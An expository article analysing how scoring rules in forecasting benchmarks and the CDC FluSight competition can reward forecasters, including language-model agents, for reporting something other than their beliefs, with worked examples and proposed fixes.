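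The midpoint is $d/2$ away from both values, so it always scores $1 - d^2/4$ if $d$ is below 2. Reporting one of the values scores 1 half the time. If $d$ is at least 1, it scores 0 the other half, for an average of 0.5.

| Gap $d$ | Midpoint | Either value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.84 | 0.68 |
| 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1.2 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| 1.41 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.6 | 0.36 | 0.50 |

The midpoint has the highest expected score until $d$ passes $\sqrt 2$. If $\sigma$ is 5, the gap of 6 points is 1.2 $\sigma$. The forecaster then expects a score of 0.64 for answering 43, a value she thinks is impossible, and 0.5 for answering either 40 or 46, each of which she thinks has a 50% chance.

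When the two values are equally likely and their gap $d$ is between $\sqrt 2$ and 2, the mean earns some credit whichever value occurs, but it is no longer the best report. When one value is likelier, with probability $p$, the mean stops being best at a smaller gap, $d = 1/\sqrt p$, which is about 1.12 when $p$ is 80%.

Answering 43 is a misreport only if the question asks for the most likely value. *FutureX* phrases its example as a request to predict what the index will be, which doesn't specify either the mean or the most likely value, and 43 is an honest report of the mean. Asking explicitly for the mean would still reward misreporting, because the forecaster scores better by naming one of the two values when the gap is 1.6. If the question asks for the most likely value, a different answer scores better when the gap is 1.2. The curve is therefore not a consistent scoring function, as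 defined earlier, for either the mean or the most likely value.

Any incentives this curve creates extend beyond the FutureX leaderboard. *Diverse by Reasoning* (2026) applied the FutureX scoring function unchanged to 25 models, on 100 questions from March to July 2026.

### When the outcome helps to set the scale

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FutureWorld*, describe a system that trains agents on questions about the next day's events, along with a daily benchmark for testing them. The training uses yes/no questions and the Brier score. The benchmark also contains numerical questions, which it scores with a relative of the FutureX curve:

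$$\max\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{(\hat v - v)^2}{T^2}\right), \qquad \text{where } T = 3\,\sigma(\mathcal V) + \varepsilon.$$

Here $\hat v$ is the agent's answer, $v$ is the outcome, $T$ is the error size at which credit reaches zero, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The factor of 3 gives credit for much larger errors than FutureX does. The less obvious change is in $\mathcal V$, the set of values whose standard deviation sets the scale. It contains the seven most recent past values and, as Wei and colleagues confirm in their description of the scorer, the outcome itself.

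Nobody can therefore know the scale when making the forecast. Let $m$ be the average of the seven past values, $s$ their sample standard deviation, and $x = v - m$ the distance of the outcome from that average. The variance of all eight values works out as

$$\sigma(\mathcal V)^2 = \tfrac{6}{7}s^2 + \tfrac{1}{8}x^2.$$

Because of the $x^2$ term, an error of a given size loses less credit when the outcome is more surprising. Han and colleagues use the price of a certain breed of hog as an example question. Suppose the price has averaged 10.00 yuan over the past week, with a standard deviation of 0.10. An answer that is off by 0.20 scores 0.48 if the price turns out to be 10.00 and 0.84 if it turns out to be 10.40.

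An error of a given size loses less credit on a surprising day, so a forecaster gains by moving her answer towards the unsurprising outcome. As long as every outcome is within reach, her best report is the mean of the outcomes, each weighted by its probability divided by $\sigma(\mathcal V)^2$. Suppose she thinks the price is equally likely to stay at 10.00 or rise to 10.40. Her mean is 10.20, but her best report is 10.09, which has an expected score of 0.76, compared with 0.66 for the mean. If the scale came only from the seven past values, her best report would be 10.20.

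A larger possible rise makes this worse. If the possible rise were to 11.00 instead of 10.40, her mean would increase to 10.50, but her best report would fall to 10.06. At even odds, her best report never exceeds about 10.09, however large the possible rise.

A forecaster who is fairly confident of a jump should still name the new price, though. For very large jumps, she should switch to it once she thinks the jump is about 53% likely, compared with 50% if the scale were fixed in advance. The formula mostly discourages forecasts of jumps that she considers possible but doesn't quite expect.

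The scale also guarantees a minimum score for always reporting the past week's average. That forecast's error is exactly $x$, and the squared scale is at least $\tfrac{9}{8}x^2$, so the score is at least $1 - \tfrac{8}{9}$, or about 11 points out of 100. When Han and colleagues tested six frontier agents over four days, average scores on numerical questions ranged from 5.2 for GPT-5.4, which would have scored higher by reporting the past week's average, to 18.8 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

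It would have needed the right seven numbers to do so, and finding them may be much of the difficulty. Wei and colleagues describe a question about migration into the Chinese province of Hebei. The correct answer was 4.48, but two versions of their agent answered about 27 because they had read a different statistic, which is a mistake rather than a way of exploiting the formula.

It is unclear whether FutureX has a similar problem, because its paper doesn't specify whether the "past 7 days" include the target day. Even if they end the day before, most of those days are still in the future when a question is asked a week ahead. The forecaster then has to guess the scale as well as the outcome, and the tolerance is wider if the whole week is turbulent.

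*Distilling Temporal Search and Reasoning* (2026) used another scale that depends on the outcome. It reran old FutureX questions without access to the original standard deviations, so it set $\sigma$ to 1% of the true answer. The paper warns that its results are not comparable with the official ones. The incentives also differ, because a larger outcome has a wider tolerance. If a forecaster thinks every value from 50 to 150 is equally likely, an answer of 148 earns about one and a half times as much on average as an answer of 100, even though she has no reason to expect a high value.

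### The case for scaling and capping errors

These rules address real problems. *FutureX* justifies partial credit on the grounds that it is particularly hard to forecast a number precisely. A rubric that required exact answers would give nearly every agent zero. Errors also need a common scale, because averaging raw errors would let the questions with the largest numbers decide the ranking. A miss of 10 is trivial for a stock index in the thousands but enormous for the market share of Windows 10, another FutureX question. Han and colleagues add that the score should drop more slowly for quantities that fluctuate more, which seems fair, since those are harder to predict.

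The floor at zero also keeps one absurd answer from distorting an average. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving with Open Worlds*, scored numerical forecasts without such a floor. Of the 23 combinations of model and software they tested, 22 had average relative errors between 0.74 and 1.11, and the other had 4.15. A few wild answers could explain that gap.

None of this requires a scale that includes the outcome. Dividing the squared error by a number fixed in advance makes scores comparable across questions, and the best report is still the mean of the forecaster's distribution. The floor on the score is harder to give up because it is useful, but it also makes the FutureX curve reward reporting the distribution's peak instead of its mean.

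### Asking for a named summary, or for a range

The strike forecaster's belief gives a different best report under almost every formula.

| Scoring formula | Best report (days) |
|---|---|
| Full marks within 2 days | 2 |
| FutureX curve with $\sigma$ = 5 days | 3.7 |
| Full marks within 2 days, half within 5 | 5 |
| Absolute error | 6.9 (median) |
| Squared error | 10 (mean) |

Only the last two call for a summary that a question writer could request by a familiar name. *WhatIf-Bench* (2026), which tests forecasts of how a quantity will develop over time, prompts language models for the median and scores them by the quantile loss at the 0.5 level, which is half the absolute error. Because the request matches the formula, a model has nothing to gain by giving any other answer. By contrast, the only goal given in FutureWorld's prompt is "to make a numeric prediction".

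A median still hides how unsure the forecaster is. *WhatIf-Bench* settled for it because requests for many quantiles produced longer outputs and formatting errors that persisted when the models tried again. Other recent benchmarks ask for more. Qin and Andriushchenko (2026), in *QuantSightBench*, asked 11 models for ranges that should contain the true value 90% of the time, on 1,000 questions taken from the news. If a range runs from $l$ to $u$ and the outcome is $y$, the penalty is

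$$(u-l) + 20\,(l-y)\ \text{if } y<l, \qquad (u-l) + 20\,(y-u)\ \text{if } y>u,$$

and just the width $u-l$ if the outcome falls inside.

The factor of 20 determines the best range. Raising the upper end by one unit always adds 1 to the penalty, and removes about 20 whenever the outcome lies above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the chance of a higher outcome falls to 1 in 20. The same argument applies at the lower end, so the best range runs from the forecaster's 5th percentile to her 95th. For the strike, that is half a day to 30 days, and a reader learns far more from it than from "2 days". Qin and Andriushchenko apply the formula to logarithms so that questions with large numbers don't dominate. Taking logarithms doesn't change the order of the outcomes, so the best range stays the same.

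Their results also show that the models' ranges were too narrow, a problem that single-number answers would have hidden. No model's ranges contained the truth 90% of the time. The best, from Gemini 3.1 Pro, did so 79.1% of the time.

Benchmarks can usually ask for ranges without changing their questions. *LEAP* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) took questions from FutureX and two other benchmarks and asked for quantiles, such as the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile, wherever the answer was a number. The forecaster who expects the index to stand at 40 or 46 could then give 40 as a low quantile and 46 as a high one. Her reader still wouldn't know that she has ruled out everything in between. Only a fuller description of her belief could convey that.

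Chen, Liang and colleagues asked for seven quantiles and a mean. They scored the quantiles with a weighted combination of interval penalties like the one above. They scored the mean by the absolute error divided by the average size of the forecast and the outcome, but reporting the true mean doesn't always minimize that error. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to an outcome of 100 and 40% to an outcome of 200. Her mean is 140, with an expected error of 34% on this measure, but she can cut that to 27% by reporting 100. This matters little here because the headline ranking uses only the quantiles.

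## When does listing more answers, or vaguer ones, earn more credit?

A forecaster who gives a range for a price can cover more outcomes by widening it, but the interval penalty grows with every unit of width. Similarly, she can tick several options on a multiple-choice question or add more claims to a written forecast, and whether this raises her score depends on how much the formula deducts for each extra answer. Several current benchmarks deduct so little that she gains by including answers she thinks are probably wrong.

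### Ticking more than one box

When a question can have several correct options, a benchmark needs some way to score a partly correct answer. The usual choice is the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of ticked options that are correct) with recall (the share of correct options that the forecaster ticked). If $Y$ is the set of correct options and $\hat Y$ is the set she ticks, then

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,|Y \cap \hat Y|}{|Y| + |\hat Y|}.$$

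The F1 score is 1 if the forecaster's selected options exactly match the correct ones and 0 if none of them are correct. If two options are correct, a forecaster who selects both plus a wrong one scores 4/5. *FutureX* gives this score for its multi-choice questions, and Han and colleagues use it for all choice questions in the FutureWorld daily benchmark.

Suppose exactly one of four options will be correct, and a forecaster gives them probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If she ticks $k$ options and the correct one is among them, she scores $2/(k+1)$.

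| Options ticked | Chance of including the correct one | Score if included | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 1 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 70% | 0.67 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 90% | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 4 | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The forecaster's best report is to tick the two answers she thinks most likely, although she knows at least one must be wrong. Ticking all four gives a reader no information, yet it earns as much credit as ticking only her favourite.

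Ticking extra options helps most when the forecaster has the least information. Someone who considers ten options equally likely expects a score of 0.10 for naming one and 0.18 for ticking all ten. Someone who is 90% sure of one option lowers their expected score by adding another. F1 therefore narrows the score gap between informed and uninformed forecasters if both choose their answers to maximize expected score.

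With two options, ticking both guarantees a score of 2/3, so naming the favourite is better only if its probability exceeds 2/3. Han and colleagues prevent this by giving zero to any answer that ticks both options of a binary question. Their rule doesn't cover questions with three options, such as their example of a Japanese football match that can end in a win for either team or a draw. The prompt for such questions allows any number of ticks. In the match from the football section, the forecaster gives the home team 42%, the draw 26% and the away team 32%. Naming the home team scores 0.42 on average and ticking both teams scores 0.49. Ticking all three options guarantees 0.50, so she maximises her expected score with an answer that rules out no result.

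FutureWorld's "simple multiple choice" questions have three or four options, at least one of them correct, so ticking every option always earns at least 40 points out of 100. Some of the six frontier agents that Han and colleagues tested averaged less than that. The averages in this category ranged from 36.7 to 47.4, and Grok 4.20, which had the lowest, would have scored higher by ticking every option.

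The "difficult" questions have five to 26 options, which puts the floor at 7.4 points. Two of the six agents, Grok 4.20 and GLM-5.1, averaged less than that. Formatting may partly explain this, because according to the prompt, an answer that includes an option's text as well as its letter will count as wrong.

Ticking every option can earn substantial credit even when the list is long. Another FutureWorld question asks which of 22 words and phrases Google will use on its next earnings call. If Google uses half of them, an agent that ticks all 22 scores 0.67.

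### How likely must an option be?

A standard result gives the F1-optimal threshold: tick every option whose probability is more than half the best expected F1 that the forecaster can achieve. Suppose she knows that $n$ options are correct but not which ones. If she ticks $k$ options with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_k$, her expected score is

$$\frac{2\,(p_1 + \dots + p_k)}{n + k}.$$

Ticking another option with probability $p$ adds $2p$ to the numerator and 1 to the denominator, which raises the fraction only if $2p$ is greater than its current value. In the four-option example, the best expected score is 0.47, so the threshold for $p$ is half that, about 0.23. The option with a probability of 0.3 is therefore worth ticking, but the one with 0.2 isn't.

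F1 can't exceed 1, so the threshold can't exceed 50%. A forecaster whose best expected score is 0.6 should tick an option she thinks has a 31% chance of being correct. A system that drafts several answers could approximate this by ticking every option that appears in enough drafts.

The result is exact when the forecaster knows how many options are correct, even if the options depend on one another. It is also a good approximation when an organiser pools the ticks from many questions and calculates one F1 for all of them, because the totals are then fairly predictable. FutureX and FutureWorld instead average the scores from separate questions, and the forecaster often doesn't know how many options are correct.

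The threshold can then fail badly. Suppose a question has 26 options. A forecaster gives 40% to the possibility that only A is correct. She gives the other 60% to the possibility that B and exactly nine of the other 24 options are correct, though she has no idea which nine. B is more likely to be correct than A, and its 60% is above any possible threshold. But ticking A alone earns 0.40 on average, ticking both earns 0.37, and ticking B alone earns 0.11. B earns little because, whenever it is correct, her answer misses nine other correct options.

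### Two descriptions of one FutureX rule

*FutureX* gives two incompatible scoring rules for its multi-choice questions. The rule in its list of metrics is F1. Under the rule in its description of the difficulty tiers, leaving out a correct option halves the score and selecting a wrong one reduces it to zero.

The two rules give forecasters opposite incentives. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 50% chance that A and B are both correct, a 40% chance that only A is, and a 10% chance that only B is.

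| Ticked | Expected score under F1 | Expected score under the tier rule |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| A only | 0.73 | 0.65 |

Under F1, she should tick both, which is also the answer most likely to be entirely correct. She should leave out B under the tier rule, even though she thinks it is more likely correct than not. Read literally, the tier rule also gives half marks for one safe option, no matter how many correct ones are missing. Ticking only one of ten correct options would earn 0.50, compared with 0.18 under F1.

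The tier rule does stop a forecaster from gaining by ticking two options when only one can be correct. FutureX's multi-choice tier includes such questions, and its example is who will win the mountains jersey at the 2025 Tour de France. FutureX also adds unrelated options to questions from prediction markets to make them harder, but these don't deter extra ticks because a forecaster can leave the implausible options blank.

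Confirming which rule FutureX uses requires checking its scoring software. *OracleProto* (Ma, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reused old FutureX questions and took the metric to be F1, which shows how other researchers understood the description but isn't evidence of what the code does.

### When 78% credit means 43% correct

OracleProto tests models on 300 questions whose outcomes are already known and filters later information out of their search results. It uses F1 only for the 37 questions marked as having multiple answers. On the rest, an answer must match exactly, so selecting several options, such as all three results of a football match, earns zero. The prompt tells the model which kind of answer to give.

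Partial credit can be generous on the multiple-answer questions. In a question about which series would be nominated for the 2026 Hugo Award for Best Series, four of the listed options were correct. GPT-OSS 120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, named one of the four and earned 0.40. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 selected six options, three right and three wrong, and earned 0.60.

Across all 37 questions, Sonnet earned 78.3% of the available credit but gave the exact set only 43.2% of the time, so its inexact answers averaged about 62% credit. The share of credit exceeded the share of exact answers by more than 27 percentage points for all 27 model configurations that Ma and colleagues tested, so it is not a measure of how often a model is right.

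Partial credit can still be deserved. A bookseller deciding which series to stock would rather know three of the four nominees than none, but exact matching gives both answers the same score. However, a model maximizes its expected exact accuracy by reporting the complete set it considers most likely, whereas it can raise its expected F1 by adding options that may well be wrong. The prompt asks for the exact correct set and doesn't mention F1, which Ma and colleagues apply only afterwards. A model that adds an option it considers 40% likely to gain credit is therefore misreporting, unless that option belongs to the set it considers most likely.

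### Rankings in which order barely counts

For a question about the top $k$ items on a leaderboard, *FutureX* gives a score of 1 if every item is in the right place. Otherwise, the score is 0.8 times the share of the real top $k$ that the forecaster named. Since a perfect list would earn 0.8 for its names alone, getting the order right is worth the other 0.2:

$$E = 0.2\,P(\text{exact order}) + \frac{0.8}{k}\sum_{i} P(\text{item } i \text{ is in the top } k),$$

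where the sum runs over the items on the forecaster's list.

Suppose a chart has two places, and a forecaster gives these probabilities to the possible results.

| First, second | Probability | Expected score if submitted |
|---|---|---|
| A, B | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| A, C | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| C, A | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| B, C | 0.15 | 0.55 |
| C, B | 0.15 | 0.55 |

Submitting A and C, in either order, scores better than submitting the most likely result, A followed by B. The score depends mostly on who is on the chart, and A and C each have a 70% chance of being on it, while B has only 60%.

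Whether this is a misreport depends on the question, as it does with the benchmark's curve for numbers. One FutureX example asks which films will be in the top ten of a Chinese ticketing site, but not in what order. For a question like that, A and C is the honest answer because it is the most likely pair. If the question asks for the ranking, the forecaster does better by submitting an order she considers less likely than another.

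On longer lists, forecasters have almost no reason to work out the order. Suppose a forecaster is certain which ten films will make the top ten, and certain of their order except within five pairs of neighbours, where either order is equally likely. Her best ordering has a 1 in 32 chance of being exactly right, so her expected score is 0.806. Listing the same films alphabetically would earn about 0.80. A list with the right films in reverse order also scores 0.80, while one with nine films in the right places and a wrong film in tenth scores 0.72.

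The rule also relies on a fixed list length, because it divides the number of correct names by $k$ and subtracts nothing for wrong ones. If the software accepted 30 names for a top-ten question, a forecaster could be nearly sure of scoring 0.8.

Giving credit for order in smaller steps makes the order matter more, but the most likely ranking still may not be the best one to submit. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can judge where AI research is heading from papers published before a cutoff date. Some of its tasks ask for a ranking of research directions, which is scored as the average of three parts: whether the top item is right, how many items are in the right position (with half credit for an item in the wrong position), and how many pairs are in the right order.

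Suppose a forecaster gives a 36% chance to the order X, Y, Z and 32% each to Y, Z, X and Z, Y, X. Submitting X, Y, Z, the most likely order, earns 0.52 on average, while submitting Y, Z, X earns 0.56. X is the most likely to come first, but it has a 64% chance of coming last, so putting it last earns more of the credit for pairs on average.

### Written forecasts and the value of being vague

Free-text forecasts give forecasters more freedom to choose how many claims to make and how precise to make them. *OpenEP* (Guan, Peng and colleagues, 2024) was an early free-text benchmark with open questions about how news stories would develop over the next 15 days. GPT-4 graded most of the answers. The benchmark's accuracy measure gave a forecast full marks if it matched at least one aspect of the actual outcome.

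Under that measure, extra claims can only help. If each claim has an independent 30% chance of matching something, expected accuracy is 0.30 with one claim, 0.66 with three and 0.97 with ten. A separate completeness measure, the share of the actual outcome that the forecast covered, doesn't fall with extra claims either.

As a partial defence, GPT-4 also rated each forecast from 1 to 5 for relevance, specificity and reasonableness, so a rambling or empty answer could lose marks there. This defence depended on how well GPT-4 graded. On a sample of 50 predictions, its ratings had a rank correlation of around 0.45 with those of human experts.

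Guan and colleagues list vague predictions among the common errors they found. One model predicted that the return of a Chinese lunar mission would attract "widespread attention and positive reactions internationally", which was nearly certain to come true and gave the reader almost no information.

ForeSci's main factual measure, F1, penalizes extra claims. A language model splits the answer into separate claims and labels each one as supported, partly supported, unsupported or impossible to check, using a hidden list of claims drawn from later papers. A supported claim scores 1, a partly supported one 0.5, and the others 0. Precision is the average score of the answer's claims. Recall is the average score of the hidden claims, each of which scores 1 if the answer covers it, 0.5 if the answer partly covers it and 0 if it doesn't. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall.

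If an answer makes $m$ incompatible guesses about a single hidden claim and one is right, its precision is $1/m$ and its recall is 1. F1 is then $2/(m+1)$, the same as on the multiple-choice question with one correct option. Two guesses can therefore still score better than one, but a forecaster can no longer get a high score by making ten.

Half credit makes vagueness harder to judge. Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that research on testing AI agents will grow, but gives only a 20% chance that it will grow mainly through one particular method. Assume again that the only hidden claim names both the trend and the method.

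Suppose a forecaster gives a 0.2 probability that a trend will occur through the method she expects and 0.7 that it will occur through another. If she names the method and gets it right, she scores 1. If the trend occurs through another method, her claim is partly supported and partly covers the target, so she scores 0.5. Her expected score is $0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.5$, or 0.55. If she mentions only the trend and it occurs, a grader may label her claim fully supported, because nothing in it is wrong, but covering only half the target. Precision is then 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67, so leaving the method out raises her expected score to $0.9 \times 0.67$, or 0.60.

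Under these labels, the precise claim scores better only if it is at least a third as likely as the vague one. But if the grader counts a true but vague claim as only partly supported, the vague forecast earns 0.45 and the precise one scores higher. The forecaster then has a reason to add detail, because a precise claim that gets only the general trend right still earns half a mark, so a wrong detail scores no lower than leaving it out.

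The precision term also doesn't deter repeating a safe claim. Suppose there are two hidden claims, and an answer makes one supported claim and one unsupported one. Precision, recall and F1 are all 0.5. If the answer restates the supported claim two more times in different words, precision rises to 0.75 and F1 to 0.60, unless the model that extracts the claims merges the repeats.

ForeSci reports a second measure, future-target alignment, which has no precision term for half of its tasks. On those tasks, the software finds the claim in the answer most similar to each part of the hidden target and ignores the rest, so adding a claim can raise the score but never lower it. The tasks limit this by asking for one direction or one root bottleneck, but the formula doesn't penalise an answer that gives several. A padded answer could still lose marks on the factual measure, which Tian and colleagues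 report alongside alignment.

In the tasks about where to submit a research project, a limit on the number of answers partly replaces a precision term. The system picks a main venue from five groups of conferences and can add up to three alternatives. Part of the score is the share of the reference alternatives that it names, with no deduction for wrong ones, so it should always name three. If its main choice is right and the reference has one alternative, naming three of the other four groups at random catches that alternative 75% of the time.

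### Crediting each target once

Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) deal with repetition more directly in *Can Large Language Models Forecast What Researchers Study Next?*. A system reads a research field's papers up to a cutoff and submits up to five ranked ideas about what comes next. For each idea, the software retrieves the ten most similar papers from roughly the next three months, and a language model judges whether any of them carries out the idea. Each of these later papers can earn credit for only one idea.

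The benchmark reports two main scores. Hit@5 is 1 if at least one idea earns credit, and Precision@5 is the number of credited ideas divided by five. An empty slot counts the same as a wrong idea, so a forecaster should always submit five.

Suppose a forecaster has one safe idea with a 60% chance of matching a single later paper and several other ideas that each have an independent 20% chance. The last column shows what Precision@5 would be if the same paper could earn credit more than once.

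| Five ideas submitted | Hit@5 | Precision@5 | Precision@5 with repeated credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe idea in five wordings | 0.60 | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Five different 20% ideas | 0.67 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Safe idea once, four others | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If the same paper could earn credit more than once, the forecaster would do best by submitting the same idea five times. Crediting each paper only once makes a varied list the best choice, and nobody has to decide when two ideas are too similar.

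The protection weakens in a crowded field, where several papers may carry out the same idea. Each rewording of that idea can then be matched to a different paper. In the benchmark, the number of later papers per forecast ranges from 35 to 1,722. Under the prompting method that scored best, each idea from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B model had an average of 1.64 matching papers among the ten retrieved, compared with 0.57 for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Crediting each idea only once, even if several papers carry it out, would stop rewordings from earning extra credit, but someone would have to decide which papers contain the same idea.

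The rule also doesn't stop a forecaster from submitting five different but vague ideas. Li and colleagues had a language model rate how general 832 of the forecasts were, without access to the later papers or to the name of the system that wrote each forecast. The least general group matched 20.5% of the time and the most general group 40.6%. Qwen2.5's ideas were broader than GPT-4.1's under all five prompting methods, and they also matched more often.

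This is consistent with breadth earning credit but doesn't prove that it does. The overall correlation between generality and matching was only 0.17, and Li and colleagues caution that differences between models, prompting methods and topics could explain some of it. They can't say how much of Qwen2.5's lead comes from breadth and how much from anticipating the field better.

The judge scores each pair of idea and paper from 0 to 3 for how specifically the paper carries out the idea, and a match normally needs at least 2. Requiring a 3 reduced the smaller Qwen2.5-7B model's lead over GPT-4.1 on Hit@5 only from 19 points to 16. This doesn't settle whether vaguer ideas earn more credit, because a vague idea can also score 3 when it specifies so little that a paper can easily carry out all of it.

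## What happens when near misses or rescaling enter a probability score?

A benchmark that asks for probabilities can use a strictly proper score, such as the Brier or logarithmic score, so that forecasters gain nothing by misreporting their beliefs. But organisers sometimes adjust these scores to give credit for near misses or to make the results easier to read, and forecasters may then expect a better score if they report something other than what they believe. The best-documented case of a near-miss adjustment comes from flu forecasting.

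### How FluSight counted near misses

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) has run flu forecasting competitions, called FluSight, in almost every season since 2013–14. In the seasons discussed here, teams made weekly forecasts of seven quantities. Four were the illness rate (the share of outpatient visits due to flu-like symptoms) one, two, three and four weeks ahead. The other three were the week the season would start, the week it would peak, and the illness rate at the peak. The organisers divided the possible outcomes into bins, such as single weeks or tenths of a percentage point, and each team gave each bin a probability.

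FluSight introduced logarithmic scoring in 2014–15 and modified it before the next season, according to *Applying infectious disease forecasting to public health*. The modified version, the multibin logarithmic score, adds up the probability on the correct bin and its neighbours before taking the logarithm:

$$\text{MBlogS}(p, y) = \log\left(\sum_{i=-d}^{d} p_{y+i}\right).$$

Here $y$ is the bin containing the outcome, $p_{y+i}$ is the probability the team gave to the bin $i$ places away, and $d$ is the number of neighbouring bins that count on each side. Scores are negative or zero, and higher is better. CDC's *Forecast Evaluation* describes a team that puts 20% on the season starting in week 44, 30% on week 45 and 10% on week 46. If the season starts in week 45, the team scores $\ln(0.6)$, or −0.51. The ordinary log score would count only the 30% and give −1.20.

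The FluSight organisers had practical reasons for crediting near misses. According to *Nonmechanistic forecasts of seasonal influenza with iterative one-week-ahead distributions* (Brooks, Farrow and colleagues, 2018), they designed the score in consultation with the participants and defined "near" as an error too small to affect policymakers' decisions much. That meant one week either way for the start and peak weeks, and usually half a percentage point for illness rates. The score is also easy to interpret, because exponentiating a team's average score gives the typical probability (strictly, the geometric mean) that it placed within the margin of error.

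Data revisions gave them another reason. CDC publishes a first estimate of each week's illness rate and revises it as late reports come in. From 2016–17 the bins for illness rates were only 0.1 percentage points wide, so a small revision could move the outcome into a different bin and substantially change a team's ordinary log score. When the five bins on each side also count, the same revision only adds or drops bins at the edges of the window.

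### Why the best report is sharper than the belief

Bracher (2019), in *An extended note on the multibin logarithmic score*, shows that this score is the ordinary log score applied to a blurred copy of the forecast. To blur a forecast, replace the probability in each bin by the average over that bin and its $d$ neighbours on each side:

$$\tilde p_t = \frac{1}{2d+1}\sum_{i=-d}^{d} p_{t+i}.$$

The sum inside the multibin score is $2d+1$ times this average, and the logarithm turns the multiplication into an addition:

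$$\text{MBlogS}(p, y) = \log(\tilde p_y) + \log(2d+1).$$

The last term is the same for every forecast, so a team can improve its score only through $\log(\tilde p_y)$. That is a strictly proper score for the blurred forecast, which means that the team does best if the blurred forecast equals its belief. If it submits its belief, the scoring formula blurs it and the result is too spread out. The team should therefore submit something sharper, which the blurring will turn back into the belief. When no forecast blurs exactly into the belief, the best report is the one whose blurred copy comes closest to it, as measured by the expected log score. (The argument assumes that the belief gives no probability to the $d$ bins at either end of the scale, which one can always arrange by adding empty bins.)

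Bracher works through four beliefs about the peak week, where one neighbour counts on each side.

| Belief | Best report | Expected score if honest | Expected score of best report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weeks 3 to 5: 1/3 each | Week 4: certain | −0.270 | 0 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 1/12, 1/4, 1/3, 1/4, 1/12 | Weeks 3 to 5: 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 | −0.447 | −0.375 |
| Weeks 2 to 6: 1/6, 1/6, 1/3, 1/6, 1/6 | Weeks 3 and 5: 1/2 each | −0.637 | −0.462 |
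| Weeks 2 to 6: 0.6, 0.2, 0.125, 0.05, 0.025 | Week 3: 0.91, week 5: 0.09 | −0.417 | −0.256 |

In the top row, an honest forecaster gets a perfect 0 if the peak comes in week 4. If it comes in week 3 or 5, only two of her three weeks count, and she scores $\ln(2/3)$. Her average score is −0.270. If she instead claims to be certain of week 4, she always scores 0, because all three possible outcomes fall within a week of it. Under the ordinary log score, the same claim would have a two-thirds chance of an infinite penalty.

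Under the third belief, the forecaster thinks week 4 is the most likely peak, but her best report gives it no probability. She instead puts half her probability on week 3 and half on week 5. Because week 4 is next to both, she gets full credit if the peak comes then, and half credit, before the logarithm is taken, if it comes in week 2, 3, 5 or 6. Someone reading her report would conclude that she had ruled out week 4.

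In the bottom row, the most likely week in the report moves from week 2 to week 3. The forecaster gives week 2 a 60% chance, but probability placed on week 3 also earns credit if the peak comes in week 2 or week 4, and she thinks there is a 92.5% chance that it comes in one of the three. Similarly, when a single-number forecast got full marks within a tolerance, the best report was the centre of the most likely interval. Here she puts 91% on week 3 rather than everything, because the logarithmic score would otherwise be ruinous if the peak fell outside weeks 2 to 4. She puts the remaining 9% on week 5, which earns credit if the peak comes in week 5 or 6.

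How misleading these reports are depends on who reads them. Someone who knew that every team had hedged could blur the forecasts in the top three rows and recover the beliefs exactly. And if a one-week error doesn't matter to a hospital, hearing "week 3" instead of "week 2" does it little harm. But FluSight also published a combined forecast, which for 2015–16 was the average of the submitted probabilities (McGowan, Biggerstaff and colleagues, 2019, *Collaborative efforts to forecast seasonal influenza in the United States, 2015–2016*). If some teams had hedged and others hadn't, no amount of blurring would have recovered the average belief from that forecast.

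### What hedging was worth in a real season

The proof also gives an upper limit on how much a forecaster can gain by misreporting. At best, her blurred report equals her belief, $p$, while an honest report is scored as the blurred belief, $\tilde p$, so her expected gain is at most the average of $\log(p_y/\tilde p_y)$ under her belief. This limit is large when the belief is narrow compared with the window of bins that count, and close to zero when it is wide, because blurring a wide and smooth distribution hardly changes it. For a bell-shaped belief about the illness rate, the limit is about 0.13 if the standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points and about 0.002 if it is a full point.

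Bracher tested the strategy on the 2016–17 national forecasts from a Los Alamos National Laboratory team whose forecasts had done very well over several years. He treated each forecast as the team's belief, calculated the best report for that belief without using the outcome, and scored both the forecast and the report against what happened.

| Target | Original forecasts | Optimised forecasts |
|---|---|---|
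| Illness rate, one week ahead | −0.30 | −0.19 |
| Two weeks ahead | −0.81 | −0.75 |
| Three weeks ahead | −0.85 | −0.78 |
| Four weeks ahead | −0.89 | −0.84 |
| Start week | −0.39 | −0.33 |
| Peak week | −0.48 | −0.43 |
| Illness rate at the peak | −0.62 | −0.59 |

The optimised forecasts scored better on all seven targets. The largest gain, 0.11, was for forecasts one week ahead, where a forecaster should be most certain and the window therefore matters most. This gain raised the typical probability credited to those forecasts from about 74% to 83%, although the optimised versions contained no new information about flu. They consisted of separate spikes with gaps between them, and Bracher doubts that public health experts could have used them.

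The test covers one team in one season, and its seven results aren't independent because they all concern the same epidemic. It is better evidence that the gain can occur with real data than of how large the gain usually is. The test also used the team's forecasts as a stand-in for what the team believed. If those forecasts were already too cautious, sharpening them would have helped even under a proper score.

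### The organisers' reply

Bracher first made the argument in a letter to the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Reich and colleagues, who had used the score to compare FluSight models, replied in the same journal. They had already acknowledged that the score was improper. They defended it as useful to public health officials, for whom a forecast within the margin is as good as an exact one. They also noted that there had been no manipulation and that the models' ranking hardly changed under the ordinary log score.

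The probability each team placed near the outcome is useful enough to publish, but that doesn't justify making it the score teams compete on. Bracher suggests evaluating forecasts with a proper score and reporting measures that are easier to interpret alongside it. Officials would still see how much probability each team placed near the outcome, and teams would have no reason to change their forecasts to raise that figure.

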